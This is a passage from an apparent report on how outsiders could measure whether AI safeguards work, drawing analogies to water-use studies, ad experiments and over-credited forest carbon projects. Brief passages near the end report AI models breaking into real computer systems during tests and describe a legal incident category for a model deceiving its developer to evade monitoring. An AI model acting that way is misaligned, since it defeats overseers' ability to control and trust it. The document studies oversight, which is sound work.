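*A cautionary tale on using panel data estimators to measure program impacts* (Wichman and Ferraro, 2017) re-examines the water letters and reports a different result. Matching combined with household effects could not reproduce the experimental result, even though earlier trends were parallel and the matched groups were well balanced. The pool of comparison households was larger, with about 150,000 from two neighbouring counties, according to the project description in *A Design-Replication Study with Panel Data and Two Control Groups* (Wichman and Ferraro, 2014). Resources' *The Challenge of Measuring Water Conservation Programs* reports that, in the experiment, the social comparison cut water use by about 5% and information alone did not reduce it.

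Wichman and Ferraro blame the failure of an assumption they call conditional bias stability, which is the parallel trends assumption applied to matched units. It requires that, among households with the same measured characteristics, the gap between the counties in the water they would use without the letters stays the same over time. Nobody can check this for the period after the letters without a randomized control group.

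Wichman and Ferraro also found that adding comparison households could increase the bias even when the new households were more like the treated ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that treated households would have increased their water use by 560 gallons without the letters. Matched households in the first comparison county increase theirs by 600, so the error is −40. Those in the second county look even more like the treated households, but officials there start fining people for watering lawns, and use rises by only 300. Pooling the two counties equally improves the balance, but the average rise is then 450 and the error is +110.

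Miranda Montero had raised the underlying problem by asking whether the first study had thousands of observations or only two, one for each county. The analysis treated each household as an observation, so its resampling drew different households from the same two counties. It could not show how the result would differ with another comparison county.

Together, the two studies suggest that combining matching with repeated measurements is more reliable than using either alone, but can still give the wrong answer. An AI analyst comparing one country that has a filter with one that does not is in the same position as the researchers in the first water study before anyone had tried the second county. Wichman and Ferraro recommend that agencies, where feasible, first try programmes in pilots with randomized control groups.

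Christie and colleagues are more reassuring about BACI designs, which had little bias in their environmental datasets. They also found that 36% of intervention studies in social science used either these designs or randomization, compared with 23% in conservation. Their non-randomized datasets, however, have no experimental result to check against, so an error shared by all the BACI estimates would go undetected. In Georgia, simple subtraction was off by 612 gallons when the true effect of the better letter was 353 gallons. The low average bias in the environmental data is a reason to prefer the design, but it gives little assurance that any single comparison is accurate.

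### Thousands of variables at Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether more data solves the problem, using 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment had about 7.3 million users, and the researchers could use over 5,000 characteristics of each person, including age, interests, past activity and Facebook's own prediction of whether the ad would work on them.

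In each experiment, Facebook had randomly divided the target audience into a test group, whose members might see the ad, and a control group, whose members could not. The researchers used this split to calculate the ad's true effect. They then ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not. An advertiser who had run the campaign without a control group would have had to make the same comparison.

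They tried two methods. The first sorted users into 100 bands by propensity score, here the predicted chance of seeing the ad, and compared viewers with non-viewers in each band. The second, double machine learning, adds a model that predicts the outcome and corrects for biases that machine learning can introduce into causal estimates. They measured lift, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action compared with the rate among the same people had they not seen it.

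| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early actions, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle actions, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final actions, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The researchers measured 1,673 combinations of experiment and outcome. Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental result in 75% of them, and estimates from propensity scores did in 89%. Gordon and colleagues published the study in 2023 with somewhat different figures but the same conclusion.

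This test met Heckman's three conditions better than most. Viewers and non-viewers came from one platform, in the same weeks, with identical measurement and a very large set of variables. The methods failed because of how people came to see the ads. People have to visit Facebook to see an ad, and those who are online more also buy more online. An auction then determines which ad they see, based partly on predictions of who will take the action the advertiser wants. Those predictions change continually, and Facebook did not keep the details of each auction. Gordon and colleagues therefore attribute the failure more to the data than to the models, and they doubt that advertisers or other platforms could do better.

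### How far an AI developer resembles an advertising platform

OpenAI's age-prediction system, which restricts accounts based on people's behaviour, has a similar structure. Selection is even more closely linked to harm when a filter switches on because a classifier has flagged a conversation as dangerous. In both cases the company selects the people it expects are most likely to have the outcome, and an outsider sees much less of the selection than the company does.

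The Facebook figures roughly indicate how much such selection could distort a study of safeguards. After propensity-score adjustment, viewers appeared to take early actions at 2.73 times the rate of comparable non-viewers, but the ad had multiplied their rate by only 1.29. Dividing 2.73 by 1.29 suggests that viewers would have been about 2.1 times as likely to act even without the ad. (This is approximate because the figures are medians, and a ratio of medians need not equal the median ratio.) Suppose a filter halves harm but goes to users whose underlying risk is 2.1 times that of their matches. Their rate of harm will be 0.5 × 2.1, or 1.05, times that of their matches, so the filter will appear to increase harm slightly. If their underlying risk were instead about 1.18 times as high, matching the error that remained in the purchase figures after double machine learning, the same filter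 would appear to reduce harm by 41%.

Advertising is a hard test of the method because its effects are small. A bias that hides a 5% effect may leave a 50% effect visible, and some safeguards may have effects large enough to detect despite the bias. The bias could also run in the opposite direction for safeguards. Selection made the ads look more effective than they were because the platform sought out likely buyers, but it would make a safeguard look less effective than it is if the developer sought out people at high risk.

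Showing ads also differs from applying a safeguard because an ad auction depends on many companies' bids, while a developer sets its own rule for a filter and can record the score that triggered it each time. An analyst could in principle match people on that score if it alone decided who got the filter and some people with the same score did not get it. Facebook's data also included up to a month of earlier purchases and similar actions, but the researchers did not use difference-in-differences. Their result is therefore strong evidence against trusting matched accounts on the same platform, but weaker evidence about comparing whole countries or products before and after a launch. The water studies are the better guide to those comparisons.

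### Checks that need no experiment

Most evaluators have no experimental result to compare their estimates with. They can still run placebo checks, which estimate effects that should be zero if the design is sound.

One check is to pretend that the filter arrived a year earlier, when nothing happened, and repeat the analysis with data from before the real launch. Corpus and colleagues did this for the petition-writing tool. The false date should fall in the same season as the real one, particularly if many users are at school, because a comparison that works in March may fail in July.

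Analysts often read too much into passing a false-date test. Suppose the estimated effect is −10 harms per million conversations at the real launch date and −2 (95% interval −9 to +5) at a false date. The second result is not significant, but its interval includes a bias of −9, nearly the whole estimated effect. A narrow interval around zero would be much better evidence that the bias is small. Even then, the test cannot detect an event that coincided with the real launch, and a pass is weak evidence if the analyst tried a dozen comparison groups until one passed.

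The next check uses an outcome that the safeguard cannot affect. Developers often release a filter together with a new model, so an evaluator of a self-harm filter might also count bad answers about medicine doses, where the filter does not operate. Suppose that, relative to a comparison chatbot, bad answers about self-harm fall by 30% and bad answers about doses fall by 20%. Something other than the filter, probably the new model, improved the answers about doses. If it reduced bad answers on both topics by the same proportion, the filter multiplied bad answers about self-harm by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, a reduction of 12.5%.

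A useful placebo outcome has the same confounders as the real outcome. Billing complaints would be a poor choice here because a better model might not change them. The filter must also not affect the placebo outcome, even indirectly. If the filter causes distressed users to leave the chatbot, the number of questions about overdoses may fall too.

The tips letter in Georgia unintentionally provided a similar check. Anyone who knew that tips alone rarely change water use would have seen the estimate of −618 gallons as a warning of bias. Subtracting it from −965 leaves −347, very close to the true −353. The subtraction works so well because a lottery decided which letter each treated household received.

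A second comparison group exposed the problem in the water studies. If two reasonable groups produce different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong, though balance alone can't show which. Agreement is less informative when both estimates could be wrong for the same reason, so it helps to choose groups whose likely biases point in opposite directions. For example, one rival chatbot may attract users who leave because of the filter, which exaggerates the filter's effect, while another may have copied the filter, which makes the effect look smaller. If the first comparison gives −14 and the second −6, and these are the only biases, the true effect lies between them, apart from chance error.

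### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a way to calculate how large a hidden bias would have to be before it could explain a result. In a hypothetical study, each account with a filter is matched to one without, and researchers record which users are harmed. Pairs in which both users or neither were harmed provide no evidence of a difference. In 100 pairs, exactly one user in each pair was harmed, and in 65 of those pairs it was the user without the filter.

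If the filter had no effect and was assigned within each pair by coin flip, the harmed user would be the unprotected one in about half the pairs. The chance of this happening in 65 or more of 100 pairs is 0.2%, so the result is statistically significant.

But perhaps no coin was involved. Parents who turn on a filter may also supervise their children more closely, and nobody recorded supervision. Let $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ be the two users' chances of getting the filter. Rosenbaum's number $\Gamma$ (gamma) limits how far their odds can differ even though the users match on everything the analyst measured:

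$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{\pi_i/(1-\pi_i)}{\pi_j/(1-\pi_j)}\le\Gamma$$

A $\Gamma$ of 1 means that the matching worked as well as a coin. With a $\Gamma$ of 2, one user in a pair could have had twice the other's odds of getting the filter. In the worst case for the study, the user who was going to come to harm anyway was always the less likely one to get the filter. The chance that the harmed user is the unprotected one then rises from one half to

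$$p=\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

and the chance of a result at least as strong as the real one, from a filter that does nothing, is

$$\sum_{k=65}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

| $\Gamma$ | Worst-case chance per pair ($p$) | Chance of 65 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.545 | 2.2% |
| 1.3 | 0.565 | 5.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 18% |

The last column passes 5% at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.29, so a hidden confounder that shifts the odds of protection by about 1.3 to 1 could remove the significance. That shift is equivalent to replacing a fair coin with one that lands 56 to 44. With the stricter limit of 2.5% in each direction, a $\Gamma$ of only about 1.2 is enough. The result is fragile, even though the original probability of 0.2% looked convincing.

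The worst case assumes that the confounder predicts almost perfectly which user in the pair comes to harm. Parental supervision surely doesn't. Rosenbaum and a colleague, Jeffrey Silber, showed how to divide $\Gamma$ between the confounder's two links:

$$\Gamma=\frac{\Lambda\Delta+1}{\Lambda+\Delta}$$

Here $\Lambda$ (lambda) is the factor by which the confounder changes the odds of getting the filter, and $\Delta$ (delta) is the factor by which it changes the odds of being the one harmed. A $\Gamma$ of 1.29 corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of 2 and a $\Delta$ of about 2.2. Supervision would therefore have to double the odds of having the filter and slightly more than halve the odds of being the one harmed. Both effects seem quite possible when parents pay attention.

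Collecting more pairs raises the critical $\Gamma$ only up to a limit. With the same 65% share, 10,000 such pairs would raise it to about 1.8, but no number of pairs could raise it above 65/35, or about 1.86. A larger effect would raise it much more. If the unprotected user were the harmed one in 80 of the 100 pairs, the critical value would be about 2.6.

No universal threshold separates robust results from fragile ones, but analysts can use the measured confounders to get some sense of scale. If knowing a user's age changes the odds of having the filter by a factor of three, an unmeasured confounder that changes them by a factor of 1.3 is plausible. Andam and colleagues' estimate for Costa Rica's reserves held up in a sensitivity test, but such checks across a whole literature have given less encouraging results. *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis* (2023) reanalysed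 37 articles from three leading political science journals, using methods that allow for departures from parallel trends, and found that only a small minority were highly robust.

Rosenbaum's bound accounts only for bias in who received protection. It does not cover harm that moves to other products, or a filter that changes how much harm the developer records. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, so if the harms were clustered, the evidence would be weaker than the table suggests at every value of $\Gamma$.

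## When the party being judged supplies the comparison

A hidden confounder can bias a study even when nobody involved has a stake in the result, but the risk of bias is greater when whoever chooses the comparison gains from a large effect. Forest carbon projects are the best-studied case. Their developers choose the site, help set the comparison and earn more money the more deforestation they claim to have prevented. AI developers are in a similar position when they report how well their own safeguards work.

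### How a forest project earns credits

*Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (2025) defines a credit as one ton of carbon dioxide that a project removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it.

REDD+ projects, which aim to reduce emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, sell credits for clearing that they say would have happened without the projects. Companies buy these credits to offset their own emissions. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first generation of these projects calculated their credits under the rules of Verra, a certifier.

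1. The developer chooses the forest to protect and one of several methodologies that Verra has approved.
2. It chooses a reference area, which is unprotected forest that supposedly faces similar pressure, and measures how fast people cleared it in the years before the project.
3. It uses a model to predict from that history how much of the project's forest would disappear without the project. This prediction is called the baseline.
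4. After the project has run for some time, the developer measures how much forest the project actually lost, and an auditor checks the report.
5. The developer subtracts the actual loss from the baseline, makes a deduction for leakage and converts the remaining hectares into carbon dioxide.

In symbols,

$$\text{credits}=(B-P-L)\times c$$

where $B$ is the baseline in hectares, $P$ is the actual loss, $L$ is the deduction for leakage and $c$ is the number of tons of carbon dioxide per hectare.

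Suppose a model predicts that a project would lose 1,000 hectares without protection, and the project loses 200. With no leakage and 300 tons per hectare, the developer receives 800 × 300 = 240,000 credits. If well-matched land elsewhere shows that the project would have lost only 400 hectares without protection, it saved 200 hectares and should have received 60,000 credits. The baseline was 2.5 times too high, but the credits were four times too high, because the calculation subtracts the 200 hectares lost from both the 1,000 and the 400. If the project would have lost only 250 hectares without protection, the same baseline would produce 16 times too many credits.

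Anyone with satellite images can check $P$, but $B$ describes something that never happened, and developers had the most discretion over it. Two of the four methodologies in the synthesis required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be within 10% of the range in the project. A third allowed 20%, and the fourth had no defined requirement. Developers could often choose between a historical average and various regression models for the prediction, and they made their own forest maps. Thales West, an environmental scientist who has evaluated many of these projects, explains in the science magazine Eos that the more catastrophic the baseline, the more credits a project can claim.

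### What outside evaluations found

Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Each evaluation used matching or synthetic controls to compare projects with unprotected forest over the same years, rather than with a prediction. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5).

A few very large projects account for much of this. Without the nine biggest issuers of credits, the ratio falls to about 4. The individual projects' ratios average 4.1, but that leaves out projects that lost more forest than their comparison land, since a ratio makes no sense for them. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru claimed less than they had achieved.

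The evaluations also suggest that most projects helped. In 36 of the 44, people cleared less forest than on the comparison land. The reduction was statistically significant for 12 projects, and only one had a significant increase. If the projects had no effect and each was equally likely to do better or worse than its comparison, the chance of 36 or more doing better would be about 1 in 80,000. This assumes that the projects are independent and that no bias affects them all, but it is good evidence that the projects slowed deforestation on average. Julia Jones, a co-author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects".

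The six evaluations are independent of the project developers but not of one another. Five of them share at least one author with the synthesis, and several use the same satellite data. One uses PACT, a method that some of these researchers have proposed for certifying future credits, so those researchers also have an interest in the debate.

The sixth came from a separate team. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, built synthetic controls for 52 projects in 12 tropical countries. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity institute where one of the authors works, 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets. Some projects had several sites, and of the 66 sites in total, 21 had significantly less deforestation than expected and 11 had more than their controls. The researchers estimated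 that about 13% of tradable credits, or one in eight, represented real reductions. The synthesis implies about one in eleven, but the two estimates are close partly because the synthesis includes Tang and colleagues' results.

### Why the claims were too high

Reference areas tended to be easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with. Swinfield and colleagues could map the reference areas for only 17 projects, partly by tracing the maps in project documents by hand. One project in Peru had a reference area right next to it, but reaching a healthcare facility, the researchers' measure of remoteness, took 13.8 hours on average from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. The matched land was scattered across Peru but resembled the project much more closely.

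Across the 17 projects, the median reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year and the median matched area lost 0.41%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may partly reflect timing, because the researchers measured reference areas in the years before the projects and matched areas during them.

The researchers then replaced one input to the calculation at a time to see how much each contributed. The median claim was that a project saved 0.95% of its forest a year, while matching gave 0.18%. Using the developers' figures for clearing inside the projects raised the estimate only to 0.20%. Replacing the matched land with the developers' reference areas raised it to 0.64%, which accounts for 57% of the gap.

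That leaves 40% for the developers' predictive models. But the developers' maps probably showed less clearing in the reference areas than the researchers' map did. Adjusting for this lowers the 0.64% to 0.35% and raises the models' share to 78%. The 57% and 78% add up to more than 100% because the map adjustment works in the opposite direction. With so few projects, it is safer to conclude that both reference areas and models mattered than to rely on either share.

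Developers could reach a high baseline without falsifying anything. For most projects, other approved methods or settings would have given more credible results. Suppose four methods are each correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 300 hectares. A developer who always uses the highest of the four predictions will overstate the baseline by about 310 hectares on average. An audit of each prediction's arithmetic would not detect this bias, because it comes entirely from choosing among the predictions.

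### The carbon industry's objections

Developers, certifiers and companies that work with them have disputed these findings. According to Swinfield and colleagues, Verra objected that the outside estimates are inconsistent because the studies use different methods. *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed criticism. It disputes a 2023 study by West and colleagues that is now one of the six evaluations. Five of the critics work for Space Intelligence, a company that supplies data to forest carbon projects, and another is an unpaid member of a Verra advisory group. They state that these affiliations did not influence their work.

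They argue that errors in satellite maps hide successful projects. Let $R_d$ be the share of real clearing that a map detects and $R_f$ the share of intact forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. If two areas of equal size really lost $D_1$ and $D_2$ hectares, the map will show a difference of

$$(R_d-R_f)(D_1-D_2)$$

With error rates from wet tropical forests, this understates the benefit by 17%. With rates from drier African woodland, it understates it by 89%.

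Swinfield and colleagues tested a related claim, that public maps detect less clearing than the developers' maps. In 36 project areas, a European Union map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' reports, which is strong evidence against the claim for this map. But Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different map, Global Forest Change. Nobody could repeat the test in the reference areas, because developers had not reported how much forest those areas lost.

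The criticism of individual matches is more convincing. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four areas in the synthetic control were mostly savanna. The project existed to keep a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of the comparison areas was in a logging concession. Of 30 synthetic controls, 24 failed stricter tests of how well they tracked the project areas before the projects began. Removing one filtering step reversed the result for seven projects. One in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

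These are good reasons to distrust the estimate for any single project, but weaker evidence that the developers' totals were right. Mitchard and colleagues also found calculation errors, and correcting them raised the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%, which is still about ten credits for every one backed by a real reduction. The poor matches and map errors have no agreed correction, so they could change the total by much more.

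Another objection is that outside studies miss local threats, such as insecure land rights or a new pressure on the forest. If developers choose places because of such threats, these studies will understate what the projects saved. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the over-crediting, in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*.

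The researchers began with 44 projects and kept the 36 in which they could match at least 80% of the sampled plots (about 7 hectares each). They excluded comparison land within 15 km of a project to limit the effects of leakage. Nine ways of estimating the effect gave broadly similar results, and on average the projects reduced forest loss by 0.26 percentage points a year. Of the 36 projects, the 23 with available certified claims had claimed about 123,100 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the researchers' estimate of 31,800. Two projects made up about half of the claimed total.

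For the sensitivity test, the researchers measured how strongly each known confounder was linked to project location and to deforestation. Accessibility, measured as travel time to the nearest urban centre, was consistently the strongest. They then recalculated each project's effect as if an unmeasured confounder one, two or three times as strong as accessibility had reduced its apparent benefit.

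| Strength of the hidden confounder | Projects that reach their claim | Projects that still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 18 |
| Equal to accessibility | 10 | 13 |
| Twice as strong | 15 | 8 |
| Three times as strong | 17 | 6 |

The paper's title is slightly stronger than this table supports. A confounder twice as strong as accessibility would raise the estimated effects of most of the 23 projects to the level they claimed. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reply that nobody has proposed such a factor, and that it would have to operate in many projects at once. They also used the type of estimate that gave the projects the largest effects, which favoured the developers.

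The test depends on accessibility being a fair benchmark. Accessibility was strongly linked to where projects were located, but no measured factor explained more than 10% of the remaining variation in deforestation in any project. A factor with three times accessibility's link to deforestation may therefore still be only weakly linked to it. Whether a logging company has permission to start cutting, for example, could predict deforestation far better than travel time does. That might well explain an individual discrepancy, but it would take many such cases to explain the overall excess.

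Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied 36 of the 71 projects with known boundaries, and 33 of the 36 are in the Americas. A badly specified model could bias the results, and the test may be misleading if confounders interact or have non-linear effects. Leakage would more likely make the projects look better than they were. Together, the studies leave little doubt that developers claimed too much overall, but by how much is still uncertain.

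### What an AI developer controls

An AI developer makes most of the same choices when it evaluates a safeguard.

| Choice | Forest carbon project | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Where to intervene | The project's boundary | The products, countries or accounts that get the safeguard |
| What to compare with | The reference area | An earlier model, another product or a set of test conversations |
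| What counts as harm | The developer's own forest map | The developer's definition of a violation and its detector |
| Which dates to use | The years before the project | The periods before and after launch |
| What outsiders can check | Satellite images of the project and other forest | Mostly what the developer publishes |

The most important difference is in the last row. Satellite records revealed the excess credits, but there is no public record of AI conversations. If a developer chose a flattering comparison, outsiders usually couldn't construct a better one.

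The incentives differ too. No one pays an AI developer for each harm it claims to have prevented, so the ratio of 10.7 doesn't show how much AI companies exaggerate. A company may want its safeguards to look effective to reassure customers and regulators, but if it is fighting an expensive legal requirement, it may want the required safeguard to look useless.

Small choices can produce either result. In an invented example, a developer adds a filter to one product and could compare it with product X or product Y, neither of which has the filter. The developer could also use a strict or a broad definition of a violation. The figures are violations per million conversations.

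| Definition | Filtered product | Product X | Product Y | Effect compared with X | Effect compared with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 → 28 | 40 → 36 | 40 → 30 | −22% | −7% |
| Broad | 200 → 180 | 200 → 190 | 200 → 170 | −5% | +6% |

All four estimates are arithmetically correct, so a developer that publishes only the first can truthfully report that violations fell 22% relative to a similar product. OpenAI's figures for its October 2025 update also depended on what OpenAI counted as a bad answer.

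Three definitions, four start dates and five comparison products give 60 possible analyses. If the filter does nothing and the 60 results are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is $1-0.975^{60}$, or 78%. Real results would be correlated because they share data, so the chance would be lower, but still far above the 2.5% for a single analysis chosen in advance.

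### What access outside reviewers have had

Few outsiders have examined a leading AI developer's private evidence, and those who have were mostly judging the risks from the models, not the effect of a safeguard. The terms of their access still show how much control a company can keep over an outside review.

Anthropic removes some material from the risk reports it publishes. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based on the internal version. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and note that they did not have the level of access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators.

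The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could judge its argument but could not check whether Anthropic had left out evidence that would have changed their view. Anthropic could also veto their review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set, and outsiders cannot know how many were blocked.

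Anthropic gave METR more access for a later assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

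Preparing data for outsiders can also reveal mistakes the developer did not know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records. Anthropic noticed the omission while collecting records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. The company had published the incomplete count in July, apparently in good faith. An analyst who used it would have understated the number of incidents by a quarter.

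A reviewer with access may still lack independence. In a newsletter article, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI labs. These facts do not show that its reviews are wrong, and METR has criticised Anthropic's work, concluding in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). Carbon markets also had outside checks, but Swinfield and colleagues point out that certification bodies, like developers, had financial incentives to issue more credits.

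### What an outside analyst would need

A summary such as "violations fell by half" is not enough for a matched comparison. The analyst would need:

- Raw counts of violations for each product and week, with and without the safeguard, since a percentage hides how few events may lie behind it.
- Denominators, such as the number of conversations or users behind each count.
- Exact rollout dates, including small trials and any new models released at the same time. An undocumented trial cost the petition study six months of data.
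- Definitions fixed before anyone sees the results. If the developer later changes its detector, it should run the new version on the old conversations as well.
- The right to choose the comparison from all the developer's products and countries, including the ones that make the safeguard look bad.

Fixed definitions are far from current practice. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

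To estimate how much harm the detector misses, the analyst also needs a random sample of conversations it did not flag. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm 900 as violations. They then read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find five more. That implies about 500 missed violations, so the detector catches about 64%. Because this estimate rests on only five missed violations, the true share could be from about 44% to 85%. The analyst would need such samples from both groups, before and after the launch, to tell whether detection had changed.

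False alarms also matter, for the reason Mitchard and colleagues give about forest maps. Suppose a filter halves real violations, from 100 to 50 per million conversations. A detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would report about 180 violations per million without the filter and 140 with it, a fall of only 22%. A developer's own data can therefore make a good safeguard look weak, so an outside check may work in the developer's favour.

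Privacy limits how many conversations a company can share, but most of this work can be done without sharing them. The analyst could write code for the company to run on its own systems, and the company would share only the resulting counts. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could read the random samples. The company could still supply incomplete records, as Anthropic did by accident, so someone would have to check that the counts cover every conversation they should.

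Carbon markets are starting to take the choice of comparison away from project developers. Newer rules use the average deforestation rate across a jurisdiction, such as a state or province, and data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement. However, the new rules still rely on past deforestation to predict future deforestation, and predictions for unprotected jurisdictions have differed from the outcome by as much as 100%. Governments might also join when they expect deforestation to fall. An analyst studying AI safeguards who chose the comparison freely but relied on last year's rate of harm would also be predicting from the past, so the AI developer would have to keep supplying data on the unprotected products after the launch.

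## Estimating the effect of testing and audit requirements

A filter can stop a harmful answer by itself, but tests and audits reduce harm only when people act on the results, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or changing how staff use the system. An analyst therefore has to measure those actions as well as the final harm. Otherwise, if the estimate shows little reduction in harm, nobody can tell whether the tests missed the problem or the developer ignored the results.

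### From a legal duty to less harm

Suppose developers would test 70% of their models for a certain flaw without any law, and a law raises this to 95%. The tests detect the flaw in 60% of the models that have it, developers act on half of those findings, and their action prevents 80% of the harm. Testing a flawed model then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%, of its harm on average. If the models would cause 100 harms with no testing at all, the law reduces the total from

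$$100\,(1-0.70\times0.24)=83.2\quad\text{to}\quad 100\,(1-0.95\times0.24)=77.2$$

This is a reduction of only 7%. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a BACI study would need about 5,700 harms in each untreated cell to detect it. If nobody had tested before the law, the reduction would be 23%. Existing practice also matters for real laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information.

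Each step needs its own measure, and each measure can mislead.

| Step | What an analyst could count | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tests the model | Models tested before release, and by whom | A developer may relabel tests it already ran. |
| The test finds a problem | Serious findings per model | More findings can mean better tests or worse models. |
| The developer acts | Releases delayed and safeguards added after a finding | The developer may have planned the delay anyway. |
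| Harm falls | Harms per conversation or user | Testing and monitoring can also increase the share of harms that somebody records. |

A low number of findings is especially hard to interpret. Audits could find few problems because they are weak, or because developers who expected an audit fixed their models beforehand, which would mean the requirement is working well as a deterrent.

Analysts should match only on what existed before the intervention, as with roads near reserves. A filter that a developer adds because of an audit is part of the audit's effect, so they shouldn't match on it.

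Some regulations have a more modest aim than reducing harm directly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policies. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. Such a law could succeed by revealing a danger regulators did not know about, even if recorded incidents rose in the same year.

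The laws also create some of the records an analyst would want. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those reports will start only when the duty starts and will come only from the developers it covers, so they cannot provide a "before" measurement or a comparison group. The reports are also exempt from public disclosure. From 2028, a state office will publish yearly summaries, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents, so outsiders will not be able to compare developers.

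The definition of an incident is also narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury, or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Even if every developer complied fully, the yearly counts could easily be close to zero.

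### A misleading comparison of recorded incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) investigated whether monitoring and reporting duties leave visible traces when AI systems fail. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, excluding categories such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. A program then searched the reports and their accompanying data for signs that each company had met various duties. One was the duty under Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act for providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale.

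| How the incident came to light | Incidents | At least partly compliant with Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% (21 incidents) |
| Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts | 456 | 5.3% (24 incidents) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Internal monitoring may make companies behave better, but there are three other possible explanations.

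Better-run companies are more likely to monitor their systems, so monitoring may get the credit for their other good practices, as a safeguard can.

The database also omits incidents that companies resolve before anyone outside hears about them. In an invented example, two companies each have 100 serious faults a year. The first monitors its systems, catches 80 faults and publishes four of them. The 20 it misses reach the newspapers. The second catches nothing, so all 100 of its faults reach the newspapers. The database then contains four internally detected incidents and 120 external ones. It omits 76 of the 80 faults that monitoring caught, and so most of the benefit of monitoring. The program would probably also mark the first company's 20 external incidents as non-compliant if the newspapers did not mention its monitoring.

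The most serious fault is that the program, when coding compliance with Article 72, counted a company's own detection of an incident as evidence that it complied. This rule would have produced a large gap even if companies in both groups had monitored their systems equally well. The study reports a p-value below 0.001, but a significance test cannot correct for one variable being partly defined by the other.

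Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems, warn against reading the gap as a causal effect, and suggest that a matched design would be better. They do not mention the third problem, and they still conclude that proactive monitoring may be the most powerful intervention available.

They also found a gap using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide: 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment with it, compared with 58.1% of the others. They treat this as support from an independent framework. But the NIST score also includes monitoring, and the program found evidence of monitoring in 45 incidents (9.4% of the total). That equals the sum of the 21 and 24 incidents in the table, so the two scores probably rely on much of the same evidence.

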